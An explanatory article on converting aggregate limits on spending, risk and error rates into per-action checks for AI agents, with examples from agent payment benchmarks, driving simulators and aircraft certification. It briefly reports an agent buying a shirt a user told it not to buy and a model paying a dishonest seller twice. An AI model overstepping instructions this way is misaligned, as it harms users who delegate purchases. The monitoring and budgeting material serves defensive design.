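# Converting aggregate harm limits into per-decision checks

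## Aggregate limits and per-decision checks

An aggregate limit is a bound on harm, cost or error summed or averaged over many decisions. A trading desk may lose only so much in a month, a radiation worker may receive only so much dose in a year, and the operator of an AI agent may accept only a small chance of a serious accident over a whole task. People and programs act one decision at a time, so keeping such a limit requires a per-decision check, which tests a single proposed action before it happens, using only the information available at that moment. How hard it is to turn an aggregate limit into a per-decision check depends mostly on what the limit bounds.

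Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a small office, and its owner sets three limits. The agent may spend at most $1,000 a month, the chance of any serious error (such as paying a fraudster) over 100 actions may be at most 1%, and in the long run at most 5% of its orders may be wrong. Products like this already exist. A minister's speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) mentions a Visa scheme that is meant to let approved agents buy within spending limits. In a survey of 25,590 people cited in *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase on its own.

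A running-total check is enough to enforce the $1,000 budget. It compares each order's price with the money left. If the agent has spent $940, a $50 order passes and an $80 order fails, even if the $80 order is a good idea.

To apply the 1% limit, the agent has to estimate how likely each action is to cause a serious error, because that probability isn't listed the way a price is. Suppose every action has a 0.1% chance of a serious error. Over 100 independent actions, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. To stay near 1%, the agent has to keep to actions with about a 0.01% chance each. The risk it took on its first 60 actions also counts against the 1%, even if nothing went wrong.

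Under the 5% limit, later orders can make up for earlier ones. If three of the first ten orders are wrong, the error rate is 30%, but it falls to 5% if the next fifty are right. A check for this limit can therefore loosen or tighten with the record so far. That would make no sense for the other two limits, because later purchases don't bring money back (refunds aside) and later good actions don't undo a serious error.

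Even a tight spending check can miss serious errors. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), twelve AI models made real payments to simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. In one task with a budget of $0.024, a seller asked two of the models to pay again for a filing sheet they had already bought. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the sheet elsewhere for ten times the price, spent $0.022 in total and passed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid the same seller twice, spent only $0.013 and failed. Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 of the tasks built around a budget but only 7 of the 26 built around dishonest sellers, so its ability to stay within budget was a poor guide to how it handled dishonest sellers.

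The 5% limit is also harder to meet than it looks. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports success rates of 30% to 67% on multi-item shopping for eight agents, with 100 trials each. The best models that Chen and colleagues tested did far better on their payment tasks, with one failure in 80. But the 95% interval for that success rate extends down to 93%, so 80 tasks are too few to show that even these models meet a 5% limit.

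### States, actions and policies

A model called the constrained Markov decision process makes these limits exact. A *state* describes the agent's situation, including what is in the cart, what day of the month it is and how much money is left. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as ordering, waiting or asking the owner. After each action, the agent collects a reward, incurs a cost and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each new state depends only on the current state and the action, which is what "Markov" means here. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

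Solving the model means finding the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within the limits. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds until it reaches a charging station.

The limit here applies to a whole policy, and someone who knows all the probabilities can search for a good policy ahead of time. A per-decision check receives only one proposed action, often from a policy that nobody could write down, and has to pass it or block it.

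### Four kinds of aggregate limit

In the formulas below, *c* is the cost of an action and *t* numbers the actions. The budget *B* is the total cost the limit allows in one window, the period over which costs add up before the budget renews. *H* is the number of actions in the window.

A hard total must stay within the budget in every possible course of events:

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{k} c_t \le B \ \text{ for every } k \le H\Big] = 1$$

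McMahan and Zhu (2023) study this form in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their limit applies at every moment, not just the last, because their costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. If costs are never negative, a limit on the final total is equivalent. The office's limit of $1,000 a month is a hard total.

The second formula limits the probability of at least one serious harm, and for the purchasing agent δ is 1% and *H* is 100:

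$$\Pr\big[\text{a serious harm occurs at some } t \le H\big] \le \delta$$

An expected total limits the average over possible courses of events, weighted by their probabilities. The owner might accept return fees of $20 a month on average, for instance:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t\Big] \le B$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this formulation among the most popular in the field, partly because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward.

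A long-run rate limits the average cost per decision as the number of decisions *T* grows without end. With a cost of 1 for a wrong order and 0 for a right one, ε is 5%:

$$\limsup_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t \le \varepsilon$$

If *T* were fixed in advance, a limit on the expected average would be a limit on the expected total divided by *T*. Because *T* can keep growing, the effect of a bad start on the average can become negligible.

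Another measure is the tail quantile, a loss that only a small share of possible outcomes exceed (called value-at-risk in finance). *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets its limit on a weighted average of these quantiles because an ordinary average can hide rare outcomes with very large losses.

### Hard limits against expected limits

The difference between a hard limit and an expected limit is easy to underestimate. McMahan and Zhu give a two-step example that fits the office's $1,000. The first order costs either $1,000 or nothing, with even odds, whatever the agent does. The second order is optional, costs $1,000, and is worth having.

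Under an expected limit of $1,000, the agent may flip a coin to decide whether to place the second order. Each order then has an expected cost of $500, so the total equals the limit. But in one month out of four, both orders cost money and the office pays $2,000.

Under a hard limit, the agent places the second order only when the first turned out to be free. It still gets the second item half the time, so the hard limit doesn't reduce what it obtains in this example. But the agent has to remember what the first order cost. Without that record, an agent that must never exceed $1,000 can never place the second order. McMahan and Zhu also prove that, besides the current state, the agent needs to know only the total cost so far, not how it accumulated.

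Rare, large costs make the gap much wider. Suppose the first order has a 1% chance of costing $50,000 and otherwise costs nothing. Its expected cost is still $500, and the coin-flipping agent still meets the expected limit, but one month in 200 costs the office $51,000. No policy could guarantee a hard limit here, since the first order alone can break it, but the example shows that an expected limit doesn't cap the cost of a single month. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls expected limits "soft" for this reason.

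The word "hard" has several meanings in this literature. Liu and colleagues use it for a threshold set at the lowest possible cost, usually zero. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) uses it for tests on single actions. For an aggregate limit, the relevant meaning is the one in the first formula above, where the limit holds in every course of events.

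An expected limit can still be reasonable for return fees, because the average over many months is roughly what the owner ends up paying. Wachi and colleagues also point out that stricter limits usually mean lower reward. An expected limit is a bad fit when one bad month could close the office.

Limits on the expected total of harm and on its probability also differ, but here the first implies the second. The chance of any serious error is never larger than the expected number of serious errors (the union bound), so an owner who holds the expected number to 0.01 also holds the chance to 1%. The reverse doesn't hold, because an agent that makes no serious errors in 99% of runs and fifty in the remaining 1% has a 1% chance of any error but an expected count of 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, find the same relation for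 robots that must stay inside a safe region. They show that with a suitable cost function the expected-total limit implies the probability limit, but that the two are not equivalent.

A limit on the probability of at least one serious error also does not discourage further errors after the first, because they add nothing to that probability. McMahan and Zhu observe this for limits on the chance of overrunning a budget, where an agent that is already over budget has no reason to stop spending.

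### Why the check has to be local

An accountant could test most of these limits at the end of the month, with complete records, but by then it may be too late to do anything. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts agents' actions by what it takes to undo them. Looking up a price changes nothing, and the agent can take an item back out of a cart. Returning a delivered order may incur a fee, and some actions have no remedy at all. Once the agent has taken an action of either of the last two kinds, better planning afterwards cannot avoid the loss. In the *Agent Money Benchmark* experiments, for example, an agent could revise its answer but could not reverse a settled transfer. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action narrows the corrections available later.

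Later choices are unknown as well. When the agent proposes its tenth order, nobody can say what the other ninety actions will be, and they partly depend on how the tenth turns out. So the check can't add up the whole month's actions, but it can and should take past actions into account. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for AI agents, separates actions that are immediately hazardous from actions that look harmless alone but lead to harm through what has accumulated. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues criticise guardrails that test every step in isolation, and they use one budget for the whole task instead. Each step has a charge, the amount it counts as using up, and the next step has to fit in the remaining budget, which is the budget minus all charges so far.

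An overseer often sees only one action. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a case where a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it. The shop can verify that the order is valid, and the payment service can verify that the charge is valid, but only the company that runs the agent has the instruction not to buy.

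Blocking an action also requires a fallback action to take instead. A purchasing agent can nearly always stop and ask, but a car in the middle of a motorway merge cannot just stop. Tomashevskiy's proofs for simulated driving have to assume that an acceptable fallback exists in every state the car reaches.

### What a proof covers

Suppose a method comes with a proof that the agent stays within its budget. The proof may be correct and the harm may still exceed the limit. Let *h* be the true harm of each action and *ĉ* the charge the check records for it. The owner wants

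$$\sum_{t} h_t \;\le\; \sum_{t} \hat{c}_t \;\le\; B$$

An accounting guarantee is a proof of the inequality on the right, that recorded charges stay within the budget, and it is mostly arithmetic. A realized-harm guarantee is a proof that actual harm stays within the limit. It also requires the inequality on the left, that the charges together do not understate the harm. Bookkeeping alone can't establish this, because it depends on how much harm actually occurs.

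*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) presents a software library that caps what an AI agent spends on calls to language models. Before each call, the library reserves a deliberately high estimate of the cost. It refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, and otherwise releases the unused part afterwards. The programming language itself prevents a program from copying a budget or spending it twice. In 382 live sessions, reported spending never exceeded the cap. But the cap bounds only reported spending, so if the provider misreports usage, the owner can pay too much even though the accounts balance. The proof also doesn't cover models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning that the estimate can't bound.

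Spending can at least be checked against a bill eventually. In Tomashevskiy's merging experiments, the check penalizes the car for getting too close to other vehicles, as a proxy for crash risk, and the theorem applies to those penalties rather than to crashes. Average collision rates across four driving tasks fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, a large improvement, but a car can still pass the closeness test and crash. The shirt is a clearer example of a problem that such measures can miss, because it cost less than $30 and every record was accurate, but the user had told the agent not to buy it.

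The first question about any method is what it guarantees, and whether that guarantee applies to charges or to harm. The second is how much it blocks unnecessarily, since a check that blocks everything keeps every limit. The third is what information it needs in advance, such as prices, probabilities or the number of decisions remaining.

According to Khan's figures, the library's default estimate sets aside four to six times the actual cost of a call. At 1,000 sessions a day and $0.50 a session, an operator who pays in advance would have $3,000 a day set aside to cover about $500 of spending. A more exact estimate reduces the amount set aside to about the actual cost, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

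A purchasing agent with a $1,000 limit can normally check an order against it because the seller states the price in advance. But nobody states the chance that an order will be a serious error, and estimating that chance by testing alone is slow. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.01% per action, the owner would have to observe about 30,000 actions without a serious error.

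## Limits on a total amount

A hard limit on a total has the simplest check of any aggregate limit. The check adds the most that the proposed action could cost to the total charged so far, and the action passes only if the sum fits in the budget:

$$C_t + c^{\max}(a) \le B$$

Here *C* is the running total and *c*<sup>max</sup>(*a*) is the worst-case charge of action *a*. Suppose the office's purchasing agent has spent $940 of its $1,000 and finds an order that costs $45, or $70 if customs adds a fee. The order fails the check, however unlikely the fee is, because a hard limit must hold whatever happens.

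This check provably keeps the total within the limit. The total starts at zero. After each allowed action, it is at most *C* plus the worst-case charge, a sum the check has already confirmed is no more than *B*. If the check blocks an action and the agent takes one with no charge instead, the total doesn't change.

### Why the running total is enough

The check uses a single number from the past, the total so far, and McMahan and Zhu showed that the agent needs no other record of its history to plan as well as possible. Their proof makes the total part of the state, so "Tuesday, empty cart" becomes "Tuesday, empty cart, $940 spent". In each larger state, the agent may choose only actions that pass the check. Two histories that end in the same larger state leave the agent with the same permitted actions, probabilities and possible rewards, so whatever is best after one is also best after the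 other. The budget is no longer a separate constraint, so any standard method for unconstrained problems can find the best policy.

Under a hard limit, the agent also doesn't need to flip coins. Every action that a coin flip might select has to be safe, so the agent may as well always take the best one. Under an expected limit, a coin flip can help, as it did with the optional second order. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) studies deterministic policies for both kinds of limit in one framework.

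An agent that ignores past costs can do arbitrarily badly. In the two-order example, let the second order be worth *x* to the office. An agent that remembers the first cost gets an average value of *x*/2, while an agent that doesn't gets nothing, however large *x* is. Giving the forgetful agent an expected limit with a smaller budget doesn't help, because the budget would have to be $500 to rule out overspending, and the first order's expected cost uses all of it.

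### Choosing well is harder than checking

The check takes one addition and one comparison, but it doesn't help to choose among the orders that pass. It would approve a $600 chair on the second of the month and then block $500 of printer toner on the twentieth.

Choosing the best set of orders is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to find the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. McMahan and Zhu turn any knapsack problem into a budget problem with a single state, in which the agent accepts or declines one item at a time. Optimal planning under a hard limit is therefore NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem. This holds even if all prices and values are whole numbers that the agent knows in advance.

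With two budgets, even finding an acceptable plan can be hard. Suppose the agent must charge each invoice to one of two accounts, and each account's budget is exactly half of the invoices' total. Staying within both budgets then means splitting the invoices into two groups with equal totals, which is also NP-hard. The difficulty comes from having to pay every invoice. If the agent were free to decline invoices, declining all of them would satisfy both budgets.

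These results describe worst cases, and everyday budgets are often much easier to plan for. The difficulty depends on how many different running totals can occur. If every price is in whole dollars, a $1,000 budget allows only 1,001 totals, and a planner can work through them all. With arbitrary fractions, each accept-or-decline choice can double the number of totals. In McMahan and Zhu's experiments, exact planning with random fractional costs took around a minute for 15 choices. An approximate method that rounds running totals down to a coarse grid handled 100 choices in about two seconds.

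Rounding down understates what the agent has spent, and at the setting used in that test the plan could exceed the budget by up to 10%. Planning with a smaller budget, about $909 for a true limit of $1,000, prevents this. Doing so made little difference to the value of the plans in the trials, but in other cases a tiny change in the budget can reduce value sharply, as when an agent has $59.99 left and the office badly needs a $60 part.

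### Dead ends

An action can pass the check and still leave the agent with no acceptable next move. For example, a car with fuel for 60 km can drive 40 km to a village, but if the nearest filling station is another 30 km away, it will run out before reaching it.

McMahan and Zhu show that there are no dead ends if every state offers an action that is certain to cost nothing. For the purchasing agent, waiting is such an action. Where none exists, the check has to include the cost of getting out again. Let *m*(*s*) be the smallest amount that is sure to get the agent from state *s* to the end of the window. If costs are never negative, an action is safe when every possible outcome, with cost *c* and next state *s*′, satisfies

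$$C_t + c + m(s') \le B$$

For the car, 40 km plus at least 30 km is more than 60 km, so the trip to the village fails the check. Applying the check requires knowing *m*, which in this case means having a map. An overseer that sees only the proposed action usually lacks comparable information.

### Spreading the budget over the window

The running-total check permits an agent to use its whole budget on the first action. Tomashevskiy's pacing rule prevents this. It divides the remaining budget *R* by the number of remaining steps, and blocks any action that costs more than the result:

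$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T-t}$$

*T* is the number of steps in the window and *t* is the number already taken. With a limit of $1,000 and 20 steps, the threshold starts at $50. If the first ten actions cost $20 each, $800 remains for ten steps and the threshold rises to $80. If they cost $50 each, the threshold stays at $50.

The total stays within the budget provided that, whenever the rule blocks an action, a fallback action exists that costs no more than the threshold. The proof is by induction. At the start, the remaining budget is *B*, which isn't negative. Suppose it isn't negative before some later step either. At least one step remains, so *T* − *t* is at least 1 and the threshold is no larger than the remaining budget. The agent takes either the proposed action or the fallback, and both cost at most the threshold. So

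$$R_{t+1} = R_t - c_t \;\ge\; R_t - \frac{R_t}{T-t} \;\ge\; 0$$

and the remaining budget isn't negative after the step. Tomashevskiy also lowers the threshold in dense or rapidly changing traffic. The argument still works with a lower threshold, although a cheap enough fallback becomes harder to find.

The paper's own theorem uses a different argument and covers fewer cases. Under it, the total cost stays within the budget if the thresholds add up to no more than the budget (plus a small numerical slack). Often they add up to more. In the example above, the first ten thresholds sum to about $601. If each of the last ten actions costs exactly $80, the threshold stays at $80 and adds another $800 over those ten actions. The thresholds then sum to about $1,401 although the agent spends exactly $1,000, so the induction covers this case but the theorem doesn't.

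Both proofs require the fallback to fit under the current threshold. This is stricter than the running-total check, which only requires the fallback to fit within the remaining budget. In the driving experiments, the fallback is the available action with the lowest predicted proximity risk. In a dangerous situation, even that action may exceed the threshold.

Pacing also blocks many purchases that the budget could cover. A $60 order fails at the first step, even though the full $1,000 is still available. An agent that needs a $300 chair has to spend nothing for 17 steps, until the threshold reaches $333. The rule therefore suits harms that build up in small amounts, such as time spent too close to other cars, better than it suits large single purchases.

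### The driving tests

Tomashevskiy tested the pacing rule in a driving simulator on four tasks (merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack), each under four traffic regimes, from stable to rapidly changing. The baseline was a DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error how good each action is. The shielded version added only the check to the same network. As mentioned earlier, the average collision rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, but the drop varied by task. In merging, the rate fell from 0.112 to 0.012. At intersections, where the relative improvement was smallest, it fell from 0.045 to 0.007.

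The tests give little evidence about pacing. They don't include a shield with a fixed threshold, so blocking close approaches could explain the whole improvement, even without a budget. The paper also doesn't report the size of the budget or the total cost in each run, so readers can't tell whether the runs stayed within the aggregate limit.

The tables of detailed results also seem to contain an error. For merging in the most changeable traffic, the shielded collision rate is 0.0198, the proximity risk is 0.0198 and the minimum distance is 19.80. The standard deviations of these three measures are also identical in every merging condition. Different quantities are unlikely to agree so closely. The size of the reduction needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

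Even with clean data, tests based on simulated proximity can show only that filtering on a warning sign reduces crashes in a simulator, not how large a proximity budget corresponds to an acceptable number of real crashes. The choice of warning sign also matters. In the average-traffic comparison, minimum distances were smaller with the shield than without it in all four tasks, so a check that simply rewarded distance would have given higher scores to the unshielded cars, which crashed more.

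### Reserving a charge before the cost is known

The cost of a call to a language model, like that of a phone call, is unknown until the call ends. Prepaid phone networks have long dealt with this by reserving credit and refunding what the customer doesn't use, much as Khan's library does. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), an internet standard for prepaid services, describes how the network can reserve credit for one stretch of a long call at a time and request more as the call goes on, so it doesn't have to guess the maximum length at the start.

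The check then has to count money that is set aside as well as money already spent. Let *S* be the settled charges (the final costs of completed actions), *Q* the reservations still open, and *r* the reservation for the new action:

$$S + Q + r \le B$$

Suppose an agent has a budget of $10, has spent $6, and wants to make a call that could cost up to $3. Reserving the $3 leaves $1 free. If the call costs only $0.80, the system records that amount as spent and releases the other $2.20, so $3.20 is free.

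As long as no action costs more than its reservation, actual spending can't exceed the budget, even with many actions under way at once. Khan's proof for the software library relies on this condition. Meeting it requires, among other things, that the provider respect the caller's maximum answer length, that prices not rise during a session, and that the estimate of the input's length be high enough. For Anthropic's models, the worst observed count was 1.88 times the raw estimate, just inside the library's safety factor of 2.

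High reservations can also block calls that the remaining budget would usually cover. If a call usually costs $0.50 but needs a $3 reservation, the agent can't make it with $2 left. In one of Khan's tests, the cap was about half a cent, too little to cover the reservation for a single call, so the library kept to the cap by not starting.

A simpler design records each action's cost afterwards and stops the agent once the total reaches the limit. This can exceed the limit because the last action starts while the total is still below *B*. The final total can come close to *B* + *c*<sup>max</sup>, or *B* + *k* · *c*<sup>max</sup> if *k* actions run at the same time.

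Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, accept this limitation for their own monitor because a language model's usage is known only after a call returns. In one of their 50 trials, the monitor halted an agent that had used 56,000 tokens (the pieces of text that providers bill for) against a limit of 40,000. They count this as a success because the monitor stopped a runaway agent, but it failed to enforce a hard limit, since the agent went 40% over.

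Khan compared the two designs on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of two cents. Five existing tools overshot the cap in each of 30 runs. Two track dollars after each call, and the other three only count steps or turns. The library with reservations never overshot. On workloads with a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same cost estimate also never overshot, so the protection in that setting comes from reserving early enough and not from anything sophisticated in the library.

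### Several agents, lost replies

With more than one agent, the order of events matters. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime system for AI agents, separates a preliminary check, which sets no money aside, from a reservation, which the system records before the action starts. If $60 is left and two agents each propose a $50 order at the same moment, both orders pass a preliminary check. With reservations, the system sets aside $50 for the first order it records, and the second fails.

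Programs that share a budget may overspend it without the error showing in their records. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes two disconnected programs that each read a remaining budget of 1, spend it and record 0. When they reconnect, both records show a plausible balance of 0, although the programs have spent 2 in total and exceeded the limit.

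Zhang's system releases a whole reservation only if the action certainly never started. When the system has a measurement, it counts the measured amount against the limit. If the action may have started and there is no measurement, the system counts the maximum.

A long silence does not prove that nothing happened. Zhu and Wang give an example with a budget of two payments, one for each of two workers. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost, and after a while the controller assumes that A has failed and returns A's share to the pool. B uses that share to make a second payment. Then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments on a budget of two.

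A longer wait doesn't fix this, because when the timer runs out, the controller still can't distinguish a request that never arrived from one whose reply is late. According to Zhu and Wang, the controller can safely release the money only if the receiving service confirms that it didn't accept the request and will refuse it from now on. Without that confirmation, the reservation has to stay charged, which preserves the limit but may make part of the budget permanently unusable.

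Another option is to divide the budget in advance. If five agents get $200 each, they can't jointly exceed $1,000, even without contact. But none of them can place a $300 order, and the others can't use what an idle agent doesn't spend. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets agents transfer unspent shares, though this requires them to be in contact. They also prove that some compromise of this kind is unavoidable, because two groups of agents that can't communicate could both spend the same unit of a shared budget.

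### When the budget renews

Most budgets renew, and how they renew changes what the limit guarantees. If a limit of 60 actions an hour uses a fixed window, the count returns to zero at the start of each clock hour. An agent can take 60 actions at 10:59 and another 60 at 11:00, which is 120 actions in about two minutes without breaking the rule. An agent that times its actions around resets can do this repeatedly.

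A rolling window counts the actions taken in the last 60 minutes, so no 60-minute period can contain more than 60 actions. A running total is enough for a single fixed window, but a rolling window needs more memory because the check must store when each past action will drop out. Two agents with the same rolling total can face different waits. An agent that took its 60 actions 59 minutes ago can act again in a minute, while one that has just taken its 60 has to wait an hour.

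The token bucket needs hardly any memory and has no resets. (These tokens are units of allowance and have nothing to do with the text fragments above.) The bucket holds at most *b* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r* until it is full. An action passes if the bucket contains enough tokens to cover its cost, and the check then removes them. Over any period of length *T*, the charges can't exceed

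$$b + rT$$

because the bucket holds at most *b* at the start, gains at most *rT* along the way and never goes below zero. Wroclawski (1997), in *Specification of the Controlled-Load Network Element Service*, uses the same bound to define how much data a sender may put on a network.

It is easy to set *b* and *r* too high. A bucket that holds 60 tokens and refills at 60 an hour allows up to 120 actions in an hour, because an agent that finds it full can spend those 60 tokens and the 60 added during the hour. For a guaranteed maximum of 60 actions in any hour, *b* plus one hour's refill must not exceed 60, as with a capacity of 10 and a refill of 50 an hour.

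| Scheme | Most actions in any 60 minutes | Most actions in any 24 hours | What the check stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 60 per clock hour | 120 | 1,500 | Count for the current hour |
| Rolling window, 60 per 60 minutes | 60 | 1,440 | Time of every action in the last hour |
| Token bucket, *b* = 60, *r* = 60 an hour | 120 | 1,500 | Tokens left and time of last update |
| Token bucket, *b* = 10, *r* = 50 an hour | 60 | 1,210 | Tokens left and time of last update |

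The smaller bucket matches the rolling window over an hour but allows about 16% fewer actions over a day. After a quiet spell, it lets the agent take at most 10 actions at once, while the rolling window allows all 60. The best scheme depends on why the limit exists. If the office receives $1,000 on the first of each month, a fixed monthly window matches the money it has. If the limit is there so that a person can keep up with reviewing the agent's actions, 120 actions in two minutes are too many, and a small bucket is the better choice.

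Where the check is made also matters. The textbook chapter *Token Bucket Rate Limiting* explains that traffic obeying a token bucket at one router can break the same limit further along, because packets pile up behind a delay and then arrive together. Similarly, if an agent sends one order a minute and the payment service stalls for half an hour, a check at the agent passes every order, but the bank may receive thirty at once.

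## Limits on the probability of any serious harm

The purchasing agent's second limit allows at most a 1% chance of any serious error over 100 actions. A running-total check can enforce it in the same way as a spending limit, by adding up the risk of each action. This works because the chance of at least one serious error is never more than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound).

The proof is short. Let *X*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if action *i* causes a serious error and 0 if it doesn't. If anything goes wrong, these numbers add up to at least 1, and otherwise they add up to 0. So the chance that anything goes wrong can't exceed the average value of the sum:

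$$\Pr[\text{any serious error}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\Big] \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr[X_i = 1]$$

The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms influence one another, so the actions don't have to be independent.

### Fixed shares

The simplest way to use the bound is to divide the budget in advance. With equal shares, each of the 100 actions gets 0.01%. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.995%, only slightly below the bound of 1%. An owner who was sure of independence could raise each share only to 0.01005%.

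If errors tend to coincide, the true chance of at least one error is far lower. If all 100 actions fail together or not at all, the chance is 0.01%, although the office would then have 100 errors at once. The bound also gets looser as the limit rises. With a limit of 50%, each action is allowed a 0.5% chance of error, and 100 independent actions have about a 39% chance of at least one error. This looseness rarely matters, because few people would accept a 50% chance of serious harm.

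The shares needn't be equal. Suppose 90 of the 100 actions are repeat orders from known suppliers and ten are payments to new sellers. The owner could allow a 0.002% risk for each repeat order and 0.082% for each new seller, which still adds up to 1%. Equal shares might block every new seller while leaving most of the repeat orders' shares unused. The division also depends on what counts as one action, since an agent that splits an order into three risky steps needs three shares.

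Sometimes nobody knows how many actions there will be. The owner can then use shares that shrink fast enough to keep their sum finite, such as

$$\frac{\delta}{i(i+1)} = \delta\Big(\frac{1}{i} - \frac{1}{i+1}\Big)$$

for action *i*, where δ is the limit. When the owner adds up the first *n* shares, the middle terms cancel and leave δ(1 − 1/(*n* + 1)), which never reaches δ. With a limit of 1%, the first action gets 0.5%, the tenth about 0.009% and the hundredth about 0.0001%. The agent can in principle go on forever, but the hundredth action gets only about a hundredth of its share under an equal split, and few orders would be safe enough to pass.

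No other series avoids this problem. If every order carries a risk of at least 0.01%, a 1% budget covers at most 100 orders, whatever the schedule. Renewing the budget every month lets the agent continue but weakens the limit. If each month independently has a 1% chance of a serious error, the chance of at least one over ten years is 70%.

### One in a billion per flight hour

Aircraft certification uses fixed shares. US rules require every catastrophic failure condition (one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft) to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines this as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and traces the figure to Concorde's certification in the 1960s.

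British regulators at the time put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a target of one in ten million for all system failures together. Analysing every hazard to check that total was impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target equally:

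$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7}, \qquad \frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

By the union bound, an aircraft with 100 such conditions meets the overall target if each condition meets its share. The team designing the brakes can then check its own work without knowing the autopilot's failure rates. Less severe failures have looser limits of about one in ten million per flight hour for "hazardous" conditions and one in 100,000 for "major" ones.

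The weak point is that the number 100 was assumed rather than counted. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions could keep each one within its share and still have three times the intended total. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability of up to three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion. It warns that its numbers aren't accident-rate goals, and that meeting them isn't enough if experience shows that a failure can happen. It has kept the old values because aircraft designed with them, under fail-safe rules, have had an acceptable safety record.

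The shares can be added without assuming that failures are independent, but showing that a design meets its share usually depends on that assumption. It would take about three billion flight hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers therefore calculate the probability from the failure probabilities of individual components. In one of the FAA's worked examples, a failure with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵ is catastrophic only if another component, with failure probability 10⁻⁵, has also failed. If the two failures are independent, their combined probability is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

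Suppose, though, that one in 1,000 failures of the first component also disables the second, perhaps because they share a power supply. The combined probability is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁸, a hundred times higher. Adding probabilities gives a valid upper bound even when failures are correlated, but multiplying them can greatly understate the risk. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the designer can show that they are independent. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however small its calculated probability.

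### Charging for risk along the way

Fixed shares suit an aircraft because its designers know its parts before it flies. A purchasing agent decides what to do as it goes, so any share set aside for an action it never takes is wasted. Setting each share when the agent proposes the action would be more useful. If past shares total 0.94%, a payment with a 0.05% risk passes and one with a 0.08% risk fails.

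Wang (2026), in *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, proves that such a check can enforce the overall limit. In the paper, an AI agent repairs software by creating other agents, some of which create more. Most of them work in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can't cause the harm in question. When an agent requests real-world authority, such as permission to deploy code, a gate estimates the risk of granting it. The gate then either grants the request and subtracts that risk from a shared budget, or refuses.

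Let *I*<sub>*i*</sub> stand for everything known when the agent selected action *i*, including earlier results and whatever led it to choose this action. Let *ĉ*<sub>*i*</sub> be the charge. The theorem has two conditions:

$$\Pr[X_i = 1 \mid I_i] \le \hat{c}_i \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \hat{c}_i \le \delta \quad \text{in every course of events}$$

If both hold, the chance of any serious error is at most δ. To prove it, start with the first *n* actions. By the union bound, the chance of any error among them is at most the sum of the separate chances. The overall chance of an error at action *i* is the average of its chance given *I*<sub>*i*</sub>, taken over everything that might have happened before. The first condition makes this no larger than the average charge. So

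$$\Pr[\text{any serious error}] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr[X_i=1 \mid I_i]\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat{c}_i\Big] \;\le\; \delta$$

This is true for every *n*, so it also holds when the number of actions has no fixed limit. The agent may choose each action based on all earlier results, stop at any time, and take actions whose errors are related.

Unlike reserved money, the risk deducted for an action must not be returned to the budget when the action turns out well. If the check returned 0.01% after every success, the agent could keep taking 0.01% risks indefinitely, and after 10,000 independent actions the chance of at least one serious error would be 63%. In Wang's scheme, cancelling a request before it can do any harm uses none of the budget, but a retry after that point requires a new deduction. Agents can share out the remaining budget like money, provided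 that nobody can copy a balance.

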